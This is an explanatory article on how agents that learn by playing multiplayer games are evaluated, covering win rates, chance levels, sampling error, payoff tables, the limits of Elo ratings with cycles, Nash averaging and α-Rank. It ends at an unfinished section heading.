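# Evaluating learned agents in multiplayer competitive games: population play and behaviour analysis

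## What a win rate measures in a game with many players

Researchers often use competitive games, from card games to simulated football, to test artificial agents that learn by playing. They usually score an agent by its win rate, the share of its games that it wins. The win rate depends on the opponents as well as the agent, so it can change completely when the opponents change.

Google Research Football, a simulator that Google researchers released in 2019, gave an early example. The researchers froze a trained agent so that it would stop learning, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to beat the frozen one but played poorly against the simulator's built-in bot. The first result alone would have looked like progress. Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, take the case as a warning that a single fixed opponent misleads. *Boosting Studies of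 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) later allowed wider testing in the same simulator by adding an online leaderboard and tools for training against many opponents.

The problem persists in current work. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens and varied how often they practised against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. The agents trained with the recipe that kept outside opponents in training were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models to beat, but they finished 17.7th out of 20 on average in a playoff against the other trained agents.

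### Policies, self-play and populations

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

In many competitive games the only reward comes at the end, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The expected reward is then the win rate minus the loss rate, so an agent with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 draws in 100 games averages +0.30. Training on that reward raises this difference against the opponents that appear in training. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent plays against anyone else, which probably explains the football result.

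The source of the training opponents therefore matters a great deal. The most common source is self-play, in which an agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself. Cross-play means games between agents that learned separately, whether with different methods or with the same method and different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, and two seeds can yield quite different policies.

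A population is a set of agents. Researchers use the word for both the opponents an agent trains against and the agents that appear in the test, and these two sets can differ. In the game that Hawili and colleagues built, a learning team plays 60% of its training games against its current self, 20% against recent saved copies, and 20% against fixed learned models and scripted opponents. Nine finished entrants then play one another in a tournament. Opponents that are kept out of training and used only to test the agent are called held-out players.

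### Duels, team games and free-for-alls

A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and general-sum when it need not be. Agents are easier to evaluate in two-player zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, because the Nash equilibrium gives them a clear target. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) point out in *Colosseum RL* that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is optimal and at worst ties. The opponent also has no third player to side with.

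Playing against the strongest known opponent is therefore a clear test of an agent in a two-player game, and it often takes little compute. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) built such a test for the card game Gin Rummy in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*. The opponent is an expert program that works out the best arrangement of its own hand exactly and follows fixed rules for everything else. It plays 600 games in about two minutes, and no agent trains against it.

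The usefulness of a win rate depends on the opponent. Trained agents beat a random player more than 99% of the time and tie with copies of themselves, as any agent must, so neither result leaves much room to see improvement. Against the expert, the best agent from self-play won about 30% of its games, and this rose to about 34% after the researchers combined the training changes that had helped.

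Such a test cannot rule out that an untried opponent would beat the agent. Researchers look for such an opponent by training an exploiter, an agent whose only task is to beat one frozen agent.

Team games keep much of this simplicity. A match between two football teams is a zero-sum game, and a win rate compares the teams as it would compare two chess players. But the result reflects the whole line-up, so if a policy controls one player out of five, its win rate also depends on the other four.

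In a free-for-all, where every player is for itself, a win can depend partly on which opponents the other players help or hurt. Two players can both gain at the expense of a third, even if the total to be won is fixed. Shmakov and colleagues give the example of an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game, in which the first two players lose money to the third. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but if both change at once, both can come out ahead. They also describe king-maker positions in three-player tic-tac-toe, where a player who can no longer win decides which of the others does. In the board game Blokus, players can form short-lived alliances by leaving each other room and crowding out a third.

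### The chance level

A win rate means little without the rate an agent would reach if it were only as good as its opponents. With n equal players and one winner, that rate is 1/n, or one half with two players, one quarter with four, and one seventh (14.3%) with seven.

Diplomacy is the standard seven-player case. It is a board game of conquest on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a language model with extra training for this game by seating it with six copies of another agent drawn from a pool. It won 22.3% of its games, the best result in the pool. That is more than one and a half times the chance level of one in seven, although the same win rate would be poor in a two-player game.

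Some Diplomacy games end in a draw, so seven equal players would each win somewhat less than one seventh (14.3%) of the time. Researchers therefore also use a sum-of-squares score, which is the square of a player's supply-centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, the squares are 256, 100 and 64, and the scores are 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores in every game add up to 100%, so equal players average exactly one seventh.

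One half is not always the right baseline in a two-player game either. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA for a two-player variant, France against Austria, and observed that France often wins only about a third of the games between agents of similar strength. A 50% win rate is therefore good for France and poor for Austria. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena in which language models play social and strategic games, similarly found that the Mafia role in Secret Mafia wins more often whichever model plays it. Evaluations usually correct for such imbalances by having each agent play both sides equally often, so that equally strong agents again average one half.

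### Sampling error

Even when the chance level is correct, a measured win rate needs a margin of error, because luck affects the result of any finite number of games. If an agent's true win rate is p and it plays n independent games, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For 200 games at a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The margin is then about plus or minus 7 points, so two equal agents can easily finish 200 games at 55% to 45%.

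Two hundred games per pairing is what Hawili and colleagues play in their tournament. They arrange them as 100 pairs that share a seed and swap starting ends, so that neither team profits from its end of the map. More games narrow the margin slowly, since halving it takes four times as many:

| Games played | Margin at a true win rate of 50% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 600 | ±4.0 points |
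| 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 9,600 | ±1.0 point |

The Gin Rummy gain, from about 30% to about 34%, is a difference between two measured rates, each with its own error. With 600 games per agent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, too wide to tell the gain from luck; with 2,000 games it is about 3. Kelidari and colleagues use 400 to 600 games for broad sweeps, which they consider enough to rank regimes but not to separate neighbouring ones, and 2,000 for their headline agents. They also warn that their best figure is slightly too high, because they chose which saved version to keep by its results against the same expert, and the highest of many noisy results is partly luck.

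When one player is much stronger, a small number of games is enough to show it. In 26 games of France vs. Austria against top human players, DORA averaged 87% with a standard error of 6 points, which is about six standard errors above one half.

The simple formula for the error of a win rate fails near 0% and 100%. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria, so the formula gives an error of zero, an anomaly that Bakhtin and colleagues point out. The Wilson interval, which *MINDGAMES* reports with its win rates, avoids this problem. For 13 wins in 13 games, it runs from 77% to 100%.

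These margins describe how much the win rate would vary if the same agents played again. They don't cover variation between training runs, and a new agent trained by the same method with another seed may play quite differently.

### How to read a payoff table

When comparing more than two agents, researchers record each agent's average result against every other in a payoff table. The table below uses invented win rates for three agents in a duel without draws.

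| Win rate of the row agent | against A | against B | against C | average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 45% | 27.5% |
| C | 60% | 55% | 50% | 57.5% |

Each row is an agent, and each column is an opponent it faced. The diagonal is 50% because each agent there plays a copy of itself. Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 100%. A beats B 90% of the time, so B beats A 10%.

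Agent A has the best average, but only because it beats B by a wide margin. C is the only agent that beats both of the others. If B is removed from the population, C also has the best average, although neither A nor C has changed. The two measures can also rank real agents differently. In a round robin of 50 Exploding Kittens agents, Ananda Kumar found that the agent that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten.

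A free-for-all needs a larger table of results than a duel because agents can be combined in more ways. Ignoring seat order and allowing copies, three agents can fill the two seats of a duel in six ways and the seven seats of Diplomacy in 36. Diplomacy researchers usually test only a few of these combinations, with one agent playing against six copies of another. The next table shows results of this kind from Bakhtin and colleagues, in sum-of-squares scores. SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), is an earlier agent that builds on human games. DORA, here in its seven-player form, learned entirely by self-play. HumanDNVI-NPU started from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning.

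| Score of one agent | among six SearchBots | among six DORAs | among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 14.3% (by definition) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 14.3% (by definition) | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% (by definition) |

In a game with many players, mirrored cells do not add up to a fixed total. A lone DORA does worse than chance (14.3%) among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot does far worse than chance among DORAs, so there is no single answer to which one beats the other. HumanDNVI-NPU is the only lone agent that does better than chance among SearchBots.

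Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need to cooperate. Two players who attack a third must agree on who moves and who supports, and their orders must match exactly. Agents trained together share conventions for doing this that an outsider lacks. The effect appears even between two training runs of DORA. A single agent from one run, playing with six from the other, scored only 7.5%, or 3.2% with the runs reversed.

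### Four weaknesses

A win rate depends on which opponents the researchers chose. It can also hide a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Among Ananda Kumar's 20 best agents, 15% of all possible trios form a cycle. Elo ratings cannot represent cycles, because they give each agent a single number and predict each agent's chance of winning from the two numbers. With three or more players, the result also depends on who else is playing and whom they attack. A win rate also does not show how the agent won, so *RTSGameBench* (2026), a test of AI models in strategy games, adds six behaviour metrics, which measure what an agent does in play, such as the resources it gathers and the enemy units it destroys.

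## Theory: when one rating can describe a group of agents

A payoff table for fifty agents covers 1,225 pairings, so researchers usually reduce the results to one number per agent. The best-known rating is Elo, which Arpad Elo proposed for chess players in 1961. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a rival method, notes that Elo remains popular in machine learning despite well-known drawbacks. One number per agent can replace the table only for some sets of results, and an exact test identifies them.

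### The formula and the update rule

Elo's formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and lies behind many other rating systems, as *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. The model gives each agent i a positive strength γᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). An agent of strength 3 therefore beats an agent of strength 1 three times in four. Elo ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale. Writing γᵢ = 10^(Rᵢ/400), where Rᵢ is the rating, and dividing top and bottom by γᵢ gives:

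P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one.

Adding 100 points to every agent's rating changes no prediction, so each rating list has to choose a reference point. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI models build, sets the average at 1000. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), in which language models play strategy board games, sets it at 1500 within each group it compares. A rating of 1600 on one list therefore can't be compared directly with a rating of 1600 on the other.

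Ratings change after each game according to a simple rule:

new Rᵢ = old Rᵢ + K × (S − P)

S is the result for agent i (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), P is the win probability the formula gave agent i, and K sets the step size, commonly 16 or 32. If an agent rated 1600 meets one rated 1500 and K is 32, the favourite gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that this rule is gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. Each game moves the ratings a small step in the direction that would have made the result less surprising.

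The formula covers only two-player games. For games with more players, the Eurogame arena turns the final placings into pairwise results, so a three-player game counts as three two-player games. The conversion discards any information about who helped or hurt whom.

### What a fitted rating preserves

Suppose every agent has played every other agent many times, and the ratings have settled. They stop moving, on average, when each agent's surprises cancel out. For every agent i:

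sum over j of (actual win rate of i against j − predicted win rate of i against j) = 0

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings stop changing exactly when they reproduce each agent's total score against the field. Many different payoff tables have the same totals and therefore get the same ratings. In rock, paper, scissors, every strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get equal ratings and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for each pairing. Three agents that decide their games by coin toss also get equal ratings.

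Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that, in a full round robin, Elo ranks agents in the same order as their average win rates, so it adds nothing to the ranking already given by the average column of the payoff table. Elo is more useful when many pairs have never met, because it accounts for the strength of the opponents each agent did face.

Ratings can lose a lot of detail. For the invented agents A, B and C in the earlier payoff table, the fitted ratings put A 188 points and C 150 points above B.

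| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 75% |
| A against C | 40% | 55% |
| C against B | 55% | 70% |

A's two win rates add up to 130% in both columns, C's to 115% and B's to 55%. Elo gets every total right, but its prediction for each pairing is off by 15 points, and it makes A the favourite against C, although C usually wins.

### The test for exactness

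The test uses log-odds. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. Under the Elo formula, i's log-odds against j are i's rating minus j's, divided by 174.

Balduzzi and colleagues state that Elo ratings can generate a payoff table if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three agents sum to zero. If Elo is exact, each log-odds value is a difference between two ratings, so the sum is (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Conversely, if every loop of three sums to zero, rating each agent by its average log-odds against the whole field, with zero for itself, reproduces every cell of the table.

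Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each pairing contributes ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the loop sums to 2.54, but Elo is exact only if the sum is zero. With the first two results unchanged, A would have to beat C 84% of the time, but A wins only 30%. The fitted ratings are equal, so every prediction is 50%.

Measured win rates almost never give a sum of exactly zero, so the sum needs a margin of error. With 200 games per pairing, the standard error here is about 0.27. The sum of 2.54 is more than nine standard errors from zero, which is far too large to be due to chance.

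When the test fails, the ratings also depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of final ratings, but that if Elo cannot reproduce a table, at least two schedules give different final ratings. In the 70% cycle, if only A–B and B–C games take place, A ends 147 points above B and 294 above C. If only B–C and C–A games take place, B finishes first and A last.

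Tang and colleagues give an example without any cycle, in which five players have a clear order of strength and player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time. But player 3 plays only the weakest player, wins 99% of those games, and ends up more than 600 Elo points ahead of player 2. After 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for their ratings were far apart. Such intervals measure the luck in the games, so they cannot show that the schedule is misleading.

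### AlphaGo and Zen

The standard real example of a cycle comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games. DeepMind also played versions missing some of these parts against one another and against older programs. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, searched those results for cycles. They found none among the AlphaGo versions alone, but found one when they added Zen, a commercial program that had been among the best before AlphaGo.

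Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to seven AlphaGo versions and Zen, then compared the ratings' predictions with the results among three of these programs. The AlphaGo version with only the value network beat the version with only the policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
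|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo named the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed as a repair, got all three right. In its simplest form it gives each agent a rating r and two further numbers, x and y, and adds a term to the log-odds:

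log-odds of i against j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The extra term changes sign when i and j swap places, as it must if one agent's gain is the other's loss. It can also represent cycles. For example, if three agents have equal ratings and their points (x, y) lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.99, each has log-odds of 0.85 of beating the next, which gives the 70% cycle. More pairs of numbers allow more complicated cycles.

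mElo's improvement over Elo is less impressive than the table suggests. Elo had eight parameters to fit the 28 pairings among eight programs, while mElo had 24, although not all of them could vary freely. A closer fit was therefore almost certain. The comparison shows that mElo can represent the cycle, but only a test on held-out results could show that it predicts better.

The evidence for the cycle comes from few games. Tuyls and colleagues give counts for some of the pairs, and these range from 63 to 133 games. At 65 games, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so if Zen and the value version played about that many, chance could explain Zen's lead. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the other two results.

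### A transitive part and a cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition, a mathematical result, to split any two-player zero-sum payoff table into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A group of agents is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The transitive part of the table is what ratings alone can produce, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

The method first converts the win rates to log-odds. It then averages each agent's row, counting zero for the agent against itself, to get that agent's rating. Finally, it subtracts the rating differences from the log-odds. For the invented agents whose pairings Elo's predictions were off by 15 points, the split is as follows.

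| Pairing | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| B over C | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each agent beats the next 69% of the time. Its size, 0.8, is a third of the loop sum. The cyclic part averages zero in every row of a full table, so neither a rating nor an average win rate shows it. Multidimensional Elo keeps the ratings and uses its extra numbers to approximate the cyclic part.

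### Where cycles are most common

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. In games that people enjoy, it argues, practice makes players better, so there is a strong ranking, but there are also many styles that counter one another. Few styles survive at the highest level, and few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. If height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

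"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist. In a long game, two agents can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then follow a prearranged script for who wins. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits while either can still win, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof doesn't show at what skill levels ordinary agents form cycles.

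The evidence for the shape is experimental. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents from search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They played all the agents against one another and used the table of payoffs to sort them into layers. The top layer holds the agents in a Nash equilibrium of the table, a mixture that no agent beats on average. Removing those agents and repeating the calculation gives the next layer. A layer has one agent when there is a clear best player among those left, and several when the agents counter one another.

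Layers were largest at medium strength in games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. But in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, layers kept growing with strength, because stronger players have to mix more strategies to stay unpredictable.

A payoff table describes only the agents in it, and the game may have many more cycles than those agents show. The researchers acknowledge that their sampling doesn't guarantee even coverage of all possible strategies, and the agents for the video game StarCraft II came from the training of a single system, DeepMind's AlphaStar. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found strong cycles among agents sampled on the 3×3 Go board, but not in the table of AlphaGo agents.

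### Cycles in human chess

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using over one billion records from the chess sites Lichess and FICS. People rarely play enough games against one another to fill a payoff table, so the researchers sorted players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a single strategy. They then counted the three-way cycles through each band and removed strategies from the table layer by layer.

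Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 in every year the researchers checked. Most players' ratings are also in this range, and the researchers suggest that the cycles help explain why so many people get stuck there, since a player who wants to improve has to learn to counter many different styles.

That explanation is speculative, and the method has two problems. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the cell with the Elo prediction, which can't produce a cycle by itself. Bands at the extremes of skill have fewer games and probably more filled cells, which may explain some of the narrowing at the top and bottom. Any average score above even also counts as a win. Neighbouring bands score almost evenly against each other, so a few lucky games can create a cycle among them.

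### Transitive but not additive

Elo can fail to describe a group of agents accurately even when the group has no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, distinguish two properties that the debate about cycles tends to merge. A game is transitive if its results fit some ranking. It is additive if, in addition, A's log-odds of beating C equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C. Elo requires additivity, which is the stronger property.

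The invented agents with the 15-point errors are transitive, because C beats both others and A beats B. Yet their loop sum is 2.40, almost as large as the 2.54 of the true 70% cycle. A large loop sum therefore shows that Elo will predict badly, but not that a cycle exists.

Bertrand and colleagues use a family of three-player games to show that Elo can get even the ranking wrong. Player 1 beats both others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. In a round robin, Elo ranks by total score, so player 2 ranks above player 1 whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. If γ is 60%, this happens when δ is above 80%. Player 2 loses narrowly to player 1 but makes up for it by beating player 3 much more often than player 1 does.

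Their alternative gives each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. When the game is transitive, the log-odds of i beating j are vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). The stronger player is the favourite, and higher consistency in either player makes the favourite more likely to win. A player with high consistency nearly always beats weaker players and nearly always loses to stronger ones.

They tested this by hiding 20% of each payoff table and predicting the missing cells, which is a fairer test than the Go comparison. Averaged over the tables from the spinning-top study, their method beat both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and it used fewer numbers per agent than multidimensional Elo. The gains were largest in highly cyclic games such as Blotto. Extra numbers made the predictions worse on tables of pure noise. They also didn't help in Connect Four, and the researchers could not explain why.

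The human data were 4.7 million chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft II games. When the chess data were limited to pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even with a minimum of 200 meetings. These are all strong players who meet often, and under the spinning-top hypothesis strong players should form few cycles, so the result doesn't show how transitive play is among mid-level players.

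Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that, leaving ties aside, a game is transitive if and only if each player can be given a single number so that, in every pairing, the player with the higher number wins more often. Elo can fail to find these numbers, but it finds them if the win rates are first squeezed closer together. Vadori and Savani also found transitive games in which the method of Bertrand and colleagues, which gives each player two numbers, predicts some winners incorrectly.

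Their measurements show how often each method names the right winner of a pairing, averaged over samples of 50 to 100 agents:

| Game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Vadori and Savani's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| Go, size 4 | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Blotto | 77% | 94% | 95% |

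Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in roughly one pairing in seven for AlphaStar and one in four for Blotto. Most of these samples also contained a cycle through every agent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that real games are mostly transitive, because one upset can create such a cycle. The length of the longest cycle is therefore a poor guide to how badly a rating will do. If 50 agents are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all 50 are in a cycle, but a ranking still gets 1,224 of 1,225 pairings right.

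### When a wrong model still predicts well

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight large datasets, including chess, tennis, Go, StarCraft and votes on language models, and rejected it for all eight. Some of these datasets contain more than ten million games, enough for a statistical test to detect departures from the model that are too small to matter, so they also measured how well each method predicted the next game.

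They scored predictions by cross-entropy, where lower is better and always predicting even odds scores 0.693. On StarCraft, Elo scored 0.571, a version of multidimensional Elo with eight numbers per player scored 0.583, and a method that only stored each pair's past results scored 0.675. In Hearthstone, where the players were 27 types of card deck with about 4,600 games each, multidimensional Elo predicted better than Elo, scoring 0.685 against 0.690.

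The difference lies mainly in the amount of data. A method's total error is the error that remains even with the best possible parameters plus the error added by having to learn them. Elo has few parameters and learns them quickly, so it does better when data are sparse. Tang and colleagues estimate that richer models overtake it at roughly 1,000 recorded games per player, and data that they generated from AlphaStar's payoff table followed this pattern. The votes on language models did not. Each of the 129 models had about 23,000 comparisons, yet the richer model did no better than Elo, which suggests that cycles matter little in those votes.

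This weakens the case against Elo for large open arenas, where most pairs never meet and a more detailed model would have little to learn from. It does little to justify Elo in a laboratory test of ten or twenty agents, where every pair can play hundreds of games and the payoff table already contains what Elo would have to predict. Researchers can compute the loop sums from the same results to check whether the rating leaves anything out. Even an exact rating describes only the agents that took part. When the rating isn't exact, entering extra copies of an agent can raise the ratings of those that beat it, a distortion that Nash averaging was designed to remove.

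## Theory: ratings computed from the whole population

Suppose four entrants play rock, paper, scissors. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and two always play scissors. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Rock beats both scissors players and loses to paper, so its average over the four entrants, itself included, is +0.25. Paper averages −0.25, and each scissors player averages 0. Rock leads only because two entrants play scissors. With ten scissors players instead of two, rock's average rises to +0.75.

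Adding copies of an agent also distorts Elo ratings. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close games against B outweigh the games between A and C.

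Near-copies are common among learned agents. One training run can leave hundreds of saved versions that play almost alike, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance whether two neural networks will play differently. Some training methods also use ratings to decide which agents to keep or replace, so a distorted rating can change the population.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating that does not change when copies of an agent are added to the population. It converts each win rate in the payoff table to log-odds and uses these values to define a zero-sum game. Two imaginary players each pick an agent, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent beats the other's. A player may also pick a mixture of agents, choosing among them at random with fixed probabilities.

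The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium of this game, which can have many. In the field with two scissors players, a mixture of one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors is an equilibrium however the two scissors players split their third. Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly a mixture spreads its probability. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique. Here it gives rock 1/3, paper 1/3 and each scissors player 1/6.

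An agent's rating is its average payoff against that mixture. With payoffs of +1 and −1, rock loses to paper and beats two scissors players, so its rating is −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0. Paper and both scissors players also get 0. With ten copies of scissors, each copy would get a weight of 1/30, and every rating would still be 0.

The weights are less even in a real cycle, such as the one in Go among AlphaGo's value version, its policy version and Zen. The policy version won every game against Zen, and a 100% win rate has infinite log-odds, so the payoff has to be the difference between wins and losses. The equilibrium is then 62.5% value version, 25% Zen and 12.5% policy version, and all three programs tie with a rating of 0. A plain average would rank the policy version first because of its perfect record against Zen.

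When one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and only results against it count. In the earlier payoff table of invented agents, C beats both A and B, so the ratings are 0 for C, −0.2 for B and −0.4 for A. A has the best average win rate but finishes last because it wins 40% of its games against C, while B wins 45%.

Balduzzi and colleagues also use a three-agent example to show that the weights can jump when the table barely changes. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 about 82% of the time, agent 2 beats agent 3 equally often, and agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 3 wins 51% of its games against agent 1, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If agent 3 wins 49%, agent 1 beats both others and takes all the weight, and agent 2's rating drops to −1.5, the lowest of the three, although none of its own results have changed. Even with 200 games per pairing, which of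 the two rankings appears would depend mostly on chance.

### α-Rank: how long each agent stays on top

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium has the same value. In other games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so the ratings would depend on which one the evaluator picked. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding even one. α-Rank (2019) uses a model of natural selection instead of equilibria.

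The model has one population for each seat in the game, and at the start every member of a population plays the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to another agent. Members of its population then compare payoffs, and each is more likely to copy a member with a higher payoff. Switches are so rare that the new agent either takes over the population or dies out before the next switch.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, use this formula for the chance that the newcomer takes over:

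(1 − e^(−αu)) / (1 − e^(−αmu))

Here u is the newcomer's payoff minus the payoff of the agent it challenges, m is the size of the population and α is the strength of selection. If the two payoffs are equal, the newcomer's chance of taking over is 1/m. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer takes over 9.6% of the time if it earns one point more than the agent it challenges, 2% if it earns the same and 0.07% if it earns one point less.

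These chances define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state is a line-up with one agent for each seat, and each step changes the agent in at most one seat. In the long run, the process spends a fixed share of its time in each state regardless of where it started, and α-Rank uses that share as the state's score. In a two-player game with identical seats, one population is enough, and each state is a single agent.

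α-Rank extends to any number of players because each step only compares what one seat earns before and after it switches, while the other seats stay the same. For any finite α the shares of time are unique, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between equilibria. In practice, evaluators raise α until the ranking stops changing. At that point the ranking depends only on whether each switch raises or lowers the payoff, not on the size of the change. In one version of rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes, the Nash equilibrium plays the three options with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each of them one third.

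Copies do affect α-Rank. In the field with two scissors players and strong selection, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors. Either scissors player can replace paper, but only the paper player can replace rock, so the process leaves paper twice as quickly as it leaves rock.

| Entrant | Plain average | Nash averaging | α-Rank, share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | +0.25 | 0 | 40% |
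| Paper | −0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| First scissors | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Second scissors | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With a single scissors player, all three entrants would get one third. Adding a copy of the scissors player puts rock ahead, as it does in the plain average.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, applied α-Rank to 16 game-playing algorithms. Fifteen were established forms of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. Language models wrote the sixteenth by repeatedly editing its code. The comparison covered more than 400 games, including some for more than two players, such as the three-player card game Skat.

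Li and colleagues used α-Rank to rank the algorithms separately in each game, then counted the games in which the new algorithm ranked above each rival. It ranked above PUCT, the search rule used in the chess and Go program AlphaZero, in 65% of the 50 games used to develop it, 62% of 19 unfamiliar games and 70% of 360 computer-generated games. In 17 games where trained neural networks guided the search, the figure was 53% with a standard error of 8 points, so neither was clearly better. These percentages don't measure how often the new algorithm won or by how much.

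### Equilibria with a referee

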